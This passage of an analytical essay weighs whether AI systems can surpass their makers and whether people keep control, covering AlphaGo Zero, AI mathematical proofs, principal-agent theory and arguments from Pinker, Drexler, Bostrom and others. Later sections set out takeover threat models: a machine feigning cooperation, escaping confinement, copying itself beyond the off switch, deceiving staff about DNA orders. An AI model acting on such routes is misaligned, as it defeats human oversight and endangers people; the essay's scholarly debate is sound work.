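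DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, did not have this limitation. Its developers gave it the rules of Go but no human games and no list of features. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. A search guided by the network then examines about 1,600 continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays complete games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions better match the search's choices and its estimates better match the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, which provides better examples for further training.

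AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on the games of human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Yudkowsky pointed out in reply to Chollet that the program had outplayed a whole tradition, not only its developers. In a small direct test of a group in May 2017, five leading Chinese professionals who could consult one another lost a game to an earlier version of AlphaGo. One game is not much evidence, but the loss is what one would expect from the results against individuals, because people who share a tradition tend to share its blind spots.

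### Learning from people and doing better than they do

Go has an excellent test of success because the rules decide who won. Developers of language models instead start by training a model to predict text that people have written. Such a model can still do better than the people it imitates, provided that they make different mistakes from one another.

Suppose that three judges each get 60% of cases right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two of them are:

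0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and with 101 such judges about 98% of the time. A model trained on the verdicts of many judges learns roughly what share of them favour each answer. If it always gives the most popular answer, it will match the majority vote and be right more often than any single judge.

The gain depends on the judges' errors being independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge. Each judge must also be right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

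Edwin Zhang and colleagues tried this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

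*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Natalie Abreu, Zhang and others, 2025) describes two ways a model can exceed its sources besides this averaging out of errors. It can learn which source to follow on each subject, as when a program follows each of three specialists in their own field. Or it can combine knowledge that no single source had put together.

Averaging and choosing the right specialist make the model as good as a well-organised group, but no better. If the judges had voted, they would also have been right 64.8% of the time, and the specialists could each have answered the questions in their own field. In practice the model may still do better, because people find it slow and expensive to organise themselves this well.

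A model can go further by combining knowledge in new ways. Most new combinations are worthless, so the model needs a test like Ashby's to pick out the good ones. Developers now train models first on human writing, then by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. The human writing gives this search a far better starting point than random noise would.

### Three proofs of autumn 2026

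Mathematics suits this approach because it has a large literature and a computer can check a fully formal proof. It also makes it easier to compare a machine with a group, since anyone can look up what specialists had already tried. In October and November 2026, AI models settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

**Matrix multiplication.** The school method for multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. The *exponent* is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach, and specialists worked on finding it for more than fifty years. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that they had brought the best known value down to about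 2.371 by 2024, and that many of them expected the true value to be 2. An OpenAI model reached 9/4, or 2.25, in a manuscript dated 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which means the specialists who expected 2 were wrong.

The October proof depends on older human work at a crucial point. In 1988 Strassen showed that a certain family of measures determines what a large computation really costs. Suppose that one of these measures gives *n*-by-*n* matrix multiplication the cost *n^P*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) derives an inequality that holds for every whole number *a* from 1 upwards:

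*a*^(8*P*/3) ≤ (2*a* − 1)^6

The right-hand side comes from the much older fact that multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications. The sixth power appears because the proof combines six rearranged versions of that problem. For large *a*, the right-hand side grows like *a*^6, so 8*P*/3 is at most 6 and *P* is at most 9/4. Since this holds for every measure in the family, Strassen's theorem implies a limit on the exponent itself.

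The new part was the construction that links polynomials to matrices closely enough to give the left-hand side. Four weeks later, Pass (2026) improved on it in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, which isolates and generalises the model's construction and obtains an explicit algorithm without using Strassen's theorem about measures.

**The Unique Games Conjecture.** In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and each value of one variable allows only one value of the other. In some games we can satisfy nearly all the constraints at once, and in others hardly any. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that telling these apart is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for doing it would give efficient methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

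Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, had spent seven years on questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September he began to hear rumours that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper proving a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on 6 October.

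In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without help from an AI, but that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a certain kind of random disturbance seldom changes the value that the code assigns to a string, yet any sufficiently rich set of linear tests detects the disturbance at least one time in eight. Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018, but could not fit them together. The model instead kept the tests simple and changed the disturbance.

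The rest of the proof draws on earlier results, several of which OpenAI's formal version proves from scratch. One is a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra, so Minzer had helped prove a result used in the proof that overtook his own.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, and it first appeared as about 17 million lines of code for a proof checker.

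People contributed much more here. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Alpöge recalls that he led them to the right analogy and that Claude then outpaced him, partly in areas of mathematics he does not know well. The analogy is with Sergei Stepanov's 1960s method for a related problem in which functions replace whole numbers.

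The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a draft guide that lists the published results the proof depends on. According to the same page, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines five days after the announcement.

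### Have machines passed whole groups?

The three proofs are better evidence than a victory over any individual. Specialists had failed to find them for 24 to 167 years, although they could read one another's papers and had computers for much of that time. A different group trained the models, and few of its members could have made a serious attempt on the Unique Games Conjecture. If we count only the staff of one company as the makers, the machine has clearly exceeded them in this branch of mathematics.

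It is harder to say whether a machine has exceeded the specialists. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture before they did. It worked from their papers, and without Strassen, Khot or Stepanov it would have had to start much further back. But the living specialists had the same papers, and each generation of mathematicians starts from the work of the last. The specialists might still have proved the conjecture later. Minzer's group had come close enough to prove a related conjecture, so its members may have been a few years away, or they may have been stuck. We can't tell which just because the model finished first.

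There is also a selection problem. If AI companies try many open questions and publish the successes, these will include questions that happened to suit their models. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), agrees that one could reasonably have raised this doubt about earlier results. But he says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He adds that forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement.

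That is a good answer to the worry about selection, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a machine acting alone. A machine and an expert proved the Riemann hypothesis together, and nobody knows how long either would have taken without the other. OpenAI's two results are better examples of a machine exceeding a group without an expert working with it, though they concern less famous problems.

The machines in these cases found proofs, given everything the groups had already written down. This refutes the idea that a machine cannot go beyond its makers' combined knowledge. Whether machines can do the same where no computer can check the answer depends on how well ability transfers between fields.

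### How far makers can extend a method

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a general argument that people who can build a machine as intelligent as themselves will be able to build a more intelligent one. He called a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
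2. They will then be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce a machine more intelligent than people.

He allowed for a disaster or a decision to stop. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence too, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot have a cleverer child by trying harder. Developers can make a network larger or train it for longer. Unlike Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, this one doesn't require the machine to design anything.

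Whether the third premise holds depends on the method. If developers trained a model only to give the answer most people would give, a larger model and more data would let it estimate the majority view more exactly, but would not make the majority right more often. A method that includes a test of success has more room to improve. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero a second time, with a larger network and for forty days instead of three. The new version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all sixty of its online games against leading professionals. So Chalmers's argument works best for methods that select by results, at least until the tests become too slow or too expensive.

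Chalmers went on to defend a version of Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to the rate of growth that such arguments depend on. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months intelligence is a thousand times its starting level, and it tends to infinity as the time nears 18 months. Thorstad points out that many quantities grow very fast for a while and then level off. He cites a 1960 model in which world population becomes infinite by 2026.

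His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold. Chip makers kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

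The figures for chips can support either side. They show diminishing returns, which is evidence against the idea that each improvement makes the next one easier. But the industry still achieved more than twenty doublings, an increase by a factor of over a million. If AI systems can do the research, companies may also be able to add researchers by running more copies.

Thorstad's objection is about how fast and how far AI would improve. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and his account of research doesn't rule out its going somewhat further. His objection counts against Chalmers's more ambitious conclusion, about a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching that level would require improvements to continue long after the first machine had overtaken its makers.

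## The case that makers keep control of a machine that surpasses them in some fields

An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture before specialists who had worked towards it for years, but this gave it no power over them. Several writers expect machines to keep overtaking people in this way while people stay in charge. They include the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, Chollet, the engineer Eric Drexler, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak, Ben Edelman, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, a machine far better than all people in many fields, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The writers' arguments for human control also differ, and each holds only under certain conditions.

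### Cleverness and power

In a 2017 essay quoted by MIRI, Chollet argued that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". If it did, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Boaz Barak agreed on this point in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Some individuals have changed history, but seldom through intelligence alone. Barak's example is William James Sidis, an American prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

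Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, add figures from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had averaged 7.4 on a scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Members of parliament had averaged 6.4, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The top mark was 9, so such leaders would nearly all have scored 9, well above the averages for these politicians and executives.

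In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains power as the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, regardless of how good he is at strategy.

As with designing AI, Yudkowsky answers that people differ too little from one another to show what a very different mind could do. Humans as a species have far more power than chimpanzees, but Barak and Edelman attribute much of that to culture. Newton went further than Archimedes because he was born later and could learn from more people. They suggest that the human talent for passing on knowledge matters more than the difference in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee.

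That is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius could take over, but a machine can read what people have written and run as many copies of itself at once. Patel notes that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals, while average IQ correlates strongly with how well countries do. The causes of the second correlation are unclear, since rich countries also have better schools. But if able groups gain much more from their ability than able individuals do, a machine running as a million copies is more like a country than like Sidis. Chollet's claim is most likely to hold for a machine that needs help from people who can easily do without it.

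### One field at a time

Pinker compares the fear of an AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in certain fields. A machine must learn about the world one field at a time, and thinking faster does not make experiments run faster.

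LeCun also thinks that all intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence. He imagines a surgeon who cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. If all intelligence is specialised, a machine could overtake people in many fields and still be very poor in the ones that matter for control.

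Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes LeCun's example with approval but draws a more worrying conclusion, that if people are specialists too, there are fields in which they can't compete at all. He lists things narrow programs could already do in 2020, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. He argues that an AI can be dangerous without being general, because it only needs to be superior "in a few strategic domains".

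A program that can steal passwords by listening is useful to a thief, but a person or another program still has to decide whose password to steal and what to do with it. Yampolskiy's condition is therefore easier to meet if the few fields where a machine surpasses people include planning. Pinker's position has also become harder to defend since 2018, when he could call every AI system an "idiot savant" and cite a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. One language model can now write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs. Researchers would have to measure how much further ability carries over between fields, because Pinker's example of gadgets and LeCun's example of a surgeon can't settle the question.

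### Testing, copying and switching off

Pinker also argues that an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on. Manufacturing the chip takes a factory with airlocks and specialised equipment, a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world. The AI's makers also have physical access to its computers, as in *2001*, where an astronaut uses a screwdriver to disable the computer HAL after it turns on the crew.

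Makers can also test and correct a machine before they use it. Eric Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, points out that developers can train a model and then freeze it, so that it doesn't change as it works. They can therefore test the same version that they later use. Unlike a king appointing a general, they can give a hundred copies the same chance to misbehave, retrain the model if some of them take it, and delete the model if retraining fails.

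But makers can only test for what they think of. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) quotes LeCun as saying that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". The paper also gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that works extremely well and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Once someone has described this outcome, designers can easily add a term about oxygen, so LeCun is probably right about the dangers they have already imagined.

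Pinker finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. But people can give an AI power through much smaller steps. Companies connect AI systems to networks and give them access to accounts because a disconnected system is less useful, and each connection is a form of the cooperation that Pinker thought the machine would lack. The people who cooperate needn't know what they are contributing to. Switching the machine off also becomes more disruptive as more work depends on it. Pinker's remedy for a malevolent, tamper-proof computer that is always on is "Don't build one," which works if everyone who could build one takes his advice.

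### People with machines of their own

Barak and Edelman note that NASA employed human "computers" until the 1960s, and that a ten-dollar calculator now does arithmetic better than any of them could. Nobody lost control to calculators, because people used them. Barak and Edelman think we should likewise compare a dangerous AI with people who have AI tools. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

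They distinguish AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because people can judge the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world. People would lose control only if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals and it was much more powerful than short-term AI in several important fields. Otherwise, people could get most of the benefits from short-term systems and use them to defend themselves.

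Barak and Edelman doubt this second condition mainly because better thinking helps less as plans get longer. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, for example, a forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more accurate can predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Business and politics also depend on many people who are hard to predict, so Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to have a much larger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would.

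Training for long plans is also difficult. If each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, and the machine gets a reward only after *H* steps, its chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − *p*)^*H*

With *p* at 1%, this is about 37% for a hundred steps and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Developers therefore have a reason to reward short pieces of work, and Barak and Edelman argue that systems trained this way won't normally develop long-term goals. They give the example of GPT-3, a language model trained to predict one word at a time. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is very easy to predict. A model that maximised its total score over a long text might make a few bad predictions at the start and then write "blah" for ever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

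Part of Barak and Edelman's argument is out of date. In 2022 they wrote that learning by trial and error had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train models on long problems, and they can reward progress along the way when a computer can check it. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. So the weakness that Barak and Edelman predicted still exists, although it may come more from a shortage of good tests than from the length of the task.

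One reader of their essay objected that scientists also pursue long-term goals. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Another reader pointed out that a machine needs only one long-term strategy that works. The machine may not need to see very far ahead, since companies that can't predict the next decade save money and revise their plans, and it could do the same.

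Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation, since it hardly helps a person talk a dog out of a bone. But people, unlike dogs, can follow an argument and transfer money, which makes them easier to deceive in some ways.

Their comparison between two firms also assumes that the human chief executive contributes something. They mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, presumably because the people had become superfluous. Yampolskiy expects people to become a bottleneck in other fields too, and eventually to be removed from control, if only implicitly. A chief executive differs from a chess player because she also decides what the firm is for, and she keeps that role as long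 as she understands her advisers well enough to overrule them.

### Directing agents who know more

Patients hire surgeons, and elected ministers command generals. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the person who carries it out the *agent*. The agent often knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. An *agency rent* is what the agent gains beyond what the principal would have to pay if she could see everything.

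Suppose that a project is worth 100 to its owner if it succeeds. An agent who works hard raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, at a cost to himself of 10. An owner who could watch him would pay him 10. If she sees only the result, she must offer a bonus *b* for success that makes hard work worth his while:

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

The bonus must be at least 25. With a bonus of 25, he expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20, which includes a rent of 10. The owner expects to keep 80 − 20 = 60, more than the 40 she would get if he made no effort. If hard work raised the chance only from 60% to 80%, the owner could tell less from the result about how hard he had worked. The bonus would have to be 50, and the rent would be 30. The owner would expect to keep 40, so she would do better to pay no bonus and accept no effort, which would give her an expected 60.

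Delegation can therefore be expensive, but in this model it never ruins the owner, because she can always choose not to ask for the work. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used such results to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will gradually gain influence until people lose control altogether. Hanson thought this scenario did not fit the large literature on agency failures.

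Carlier and Davidson checked whether that literature counts against Christiano. When they asked him, he said that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. The danger comes later, when AI systems have accumulated enough of them to have more influence than people do. Models of agency don't cover this danger. Carlier and Davidson remark that if an agent buys a gun with his wages and shoots the principal, the harm doesn't count as an agency rent.

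Carlier and Davidson also looked at the more sudden disasters that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, and found that most models exclude them by assumption. In these models, the principal knows everything the agent might do, as the owner in the example does. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong made this reliance on enforcement his main objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop an AI that tries.

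Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should make the argument for that view, and some researchers have begun to use the economists' tools he relied on. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and cites recent evidence that some are willing to deceive people. Because hidden aims are no longer only hypothetical, the framework is more relevant and Hanson's conclusion is less comforting.

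Principals have some advantages over AI agents that they lack over people. Copying an AI is much easier than training another surgeon, so owners can make agents compete, which tends to reduce rents. Drexler would go further and never give one agent the whole job. In his scheme, several systems propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans, and specialised systems then carry out tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority. He compares this to the way people organise a space mission, which nobody understands in full. The scheme requires the critics to be independent, so that they report faults in each other's work instead of concealing them.

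In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. According to a summary of the essay, their methods include auditing, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs, which are familiar from banking and computer security. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt such methods.

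Pinker's evidence for relying on institutions comes from political history. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he points out that rich democracies have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but laws and norms have kept them from doing so, while governments persecuted dissidents even when they had only quills and inkwells. But the laws and norms in his examples restrained people, who live among those they govern and can lose elections or go to prison. To control an AI, an institution must detect what it has done and impose a consequence in time. Kapoor and colleagues themselves think existing institutions need serious reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

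### Intelligence without ambition

Even a machine that could take control might not be motivated to do so. Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence with motivation because the two occur together in humans. Natural selection is competitive, so it produced brains that reason and also want to dominate rivals. Engineers can design a machine that has the ability to reason without the desire to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in 2019, and LeCun often remarks that the people who most want to be in charge are seldom the most intelligent.

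Drexler argues more specifically that natural selection favored animals that preserved themselves, whereas developers select models for doing tasks well and don't make survival part of the training objective. A model may therefore reason brilliantly about self-preservation without having it as a goal. He admits that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, but he thinks useful work seldom requires such a goal. For example, a system asked to finish a report by Friday within a budget has completed its task once the report is finished.

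This argument is strong against the idea that intelligence automatically brings a lust for power. Bostrom argues instead that most goals would give a capable machine some reason to seek power. Drexler's answer depends on developers continuing to give machines limited tasks, but they may find it profitable to ask a machine to make a company grow as fast as possible.

Pinker also says that a brilliant machine wouldn't turn everyone into paper clips through a silly misunderstanding, because interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as he first argues, a machine may understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. He also has to assume that training gives the machine the aim of doing what they meant.

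### A machine that designs proteins

Suppose a drug company owns a machine that designs proteins better than any person can. Someone describes a target, for instance a molecule on the surface of a tumour, and the machine returns a sequence of amino acids, the units from which cells build proteins. Technicians order DNA that encodes the sequence, put it into cells, collect the protein and measure whether it sticks to the target. If it does, the company tests the protein on animals and then on patients. The company controls the machine's funding, the laboratory and the computers.

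The machine's superiority gives it no power over the company. It can't approve its own budget or make anything, and its skill at fitting molecules together doesn't help it persuade the head of the laboratory. The staff can stop it by closing a program. They can also correct it without understanding its designs, because they can measure what the proteins do. If it proposes proteins that stick to healthy tissue as well as to tumours, the animal tests will probably show this, and the staff can add healthy tissue to the test the machine has to pass.

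They may still learn of some harms too late. If a protein causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such case:

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

The company would then sell the drug and discover the harm afterwards, much as Wiener's bottle manufacturer learned of his problem from his accounts. It could still withdraw the drug, so it would have kept its power over the machine but failed to prevent the harm. It might also hesitate to shut down a machine that produced most of its income, just as it might hesitate to cut off its electricity supply.

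The machine brings power, and most of it goes to the company. Rivals without such a machine lose business. Yampolskiy's few strategic domains could well include protein design, since many toxins are proteins. But an employee who asks for a toxin and has a laboratory to make it in is much more dangerous than a machine that can only print the sequence.

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses protein design to argue for the opposite conclusion. If an agent could work out which sequence would fold into any shape it wanted, it could build its own biology and eventually other molecular machines. He asks in what sense it would then still depend on the rest of the human economy. It would need people to make the first molecules, but that may not require much. Commercial firms make DNA to order, so an email account and a modest budget would give a machine a way of acting outside the company. The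 years that clinical trials take, which Kapoor and colleagues mention as a bottleneck, would not slow it down, because trials delay only those who want permission to sell a drug.

The staff might not recognise a dangerous order either. Yudkowsky says that someone in 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not have known that it cooled a house, because nobody then understood how pressure affects temperature. A biologist might likewise not know what an unfamiliar sequence does. She would then have to make a small sample under safe conditions and test it, or ask another machine.

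Besides skill with proteins, Yudkowsky's agent has a purpose of its own and the ability to plan a series of orders and answer a supplier who asks what they are for. The company's machine has neither that purpose nor those abilities, and an email account alone wouldn't provide them. If the company connected it to a system that was also better than the staff at planning and dealing with people, the company's control would depend on whether the staff could still recognize a false explanation for an order.

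## The case that superiority in every field would end that advantage

The drug company's staff planned the tests, judged the explanations and guarded the network, and a generally superior machine would be better than they are at all of this. The argument that its makers would then lose control runs roughly as follows:

1. Planning, persuasion, breaking into computer systems and scientific research are all fields, so a generally superior machine does better at them than the best people.
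2. The makers have other advantages. They have greater numbers, and they have the money, the law and the power switch on their side. But they use these advantages through the same skills.
3. The advantages are therefore worth less as the machine pulls ahead in those skills. Beyond some point, they are not enough to correct or stop it.
4. The machine has goals that its makers would reject, and these give it a reason to resist.
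5. So the makers lose control.

The power switch illustrates the second premise. Flipping it takes no intelligence, but first somebody has to notice that the machine is doing something wrong, disbelieve its explanation and persuade colleagues who depend on its work. They must also act before the machine has copied itself to computers the switch doesn't turn off. At each step, a person competes with the machine at something it does better.

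### Turing's prediction

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In the same year, however, Turing also imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant the prediction that machines would take control.

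Turing concluded that machines would take control, but he gave reasons only to expect that they would become more intelligent than people, not that they would want to take charge or be able to. The machine he described had no hands or feet and spent its time on games such as chess and Go, and its mechanic could return it to an earlier state if he suspected a fault. In *Erewhon*, a scholar warns that machines will come to rule because people depend on them and spend their lives tending them, and his alarmed countrymen destroy theirs. Machines could gain control in that way without planning anything, but later writers have mostly argued that a machine would take control through its own skill at planning.

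### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the skills such a machine would need. A reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers":

| Superpower | What a machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
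| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

A machine needn't start with all six abilities. If it is excellent at AI research but bad with people, it may be able to design the improvements that would make it good with people. Bostrom says such abilities are within its indirect reach. Unlike in ordinary transfer, the skill doesn't carry over by itself. The machine has to work to acquire it, which takes computing power, data and probably practice on real people, who may notice. AI research is also a special case, since a machine good only at hacking could steal a bank's money but wouldn't know how to use it.

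In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a machine that sets off an intelligence explosion like the one Good described and quickly acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. It prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping confinement if necessary, and acts openly only when it no longer thinks anyone can stop it.

By then it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a machine takes a week to go from human level to superintelligence, the leader will finish before the rival starts, but if it takes thirty years, the rival will be close behind throughout. Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth therefore matter here, even if machines eventually far surpass people.

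Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. It follows almost trivially that people would struggle to control a machine with such an ability. But a machine that is better than the best individual in every field meets a much lower standard.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, makes this difference one of her main objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Like Barak and Edelman, she argues that people owe their power more to shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might speed up such a project, but we shouldn't expect it to build better weapons alone. It also wouldn't necessarily grow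 rich from its work, because the wages would probably go to its owners.

This is a good objection to the idea that a single machine slightly ahead of the best people could take over. It is weaker if many copies work together, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

She also questions how much room there is for improvement. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and in some important fields people may already be near the limit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that progress is unlikely to stop at human ability, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. These are good reasons to expect faster and larger artificial minds, but only testing can show how much more persuasive such a mind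 would be.

### Gorillas and babies

Other writers argue from cases in which one species is more intelligent than another. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls the loss of human control the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence* but adds that people have one advantage, since they get to make the first move.

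The comparison with gorillas shows that the stronger side needn't be hostile. People cleared forests because they wanted the land, and most had nothing against gorillas. The comparison is weaker evidence that intelligence brings power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, points out that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to a human as a human is to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, and Grace similarly observes that elephants do not rule gnats.

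Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said since leaving Google in 2023 that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He gives one exception, a baby controlling its mother, and credits it to evolution.

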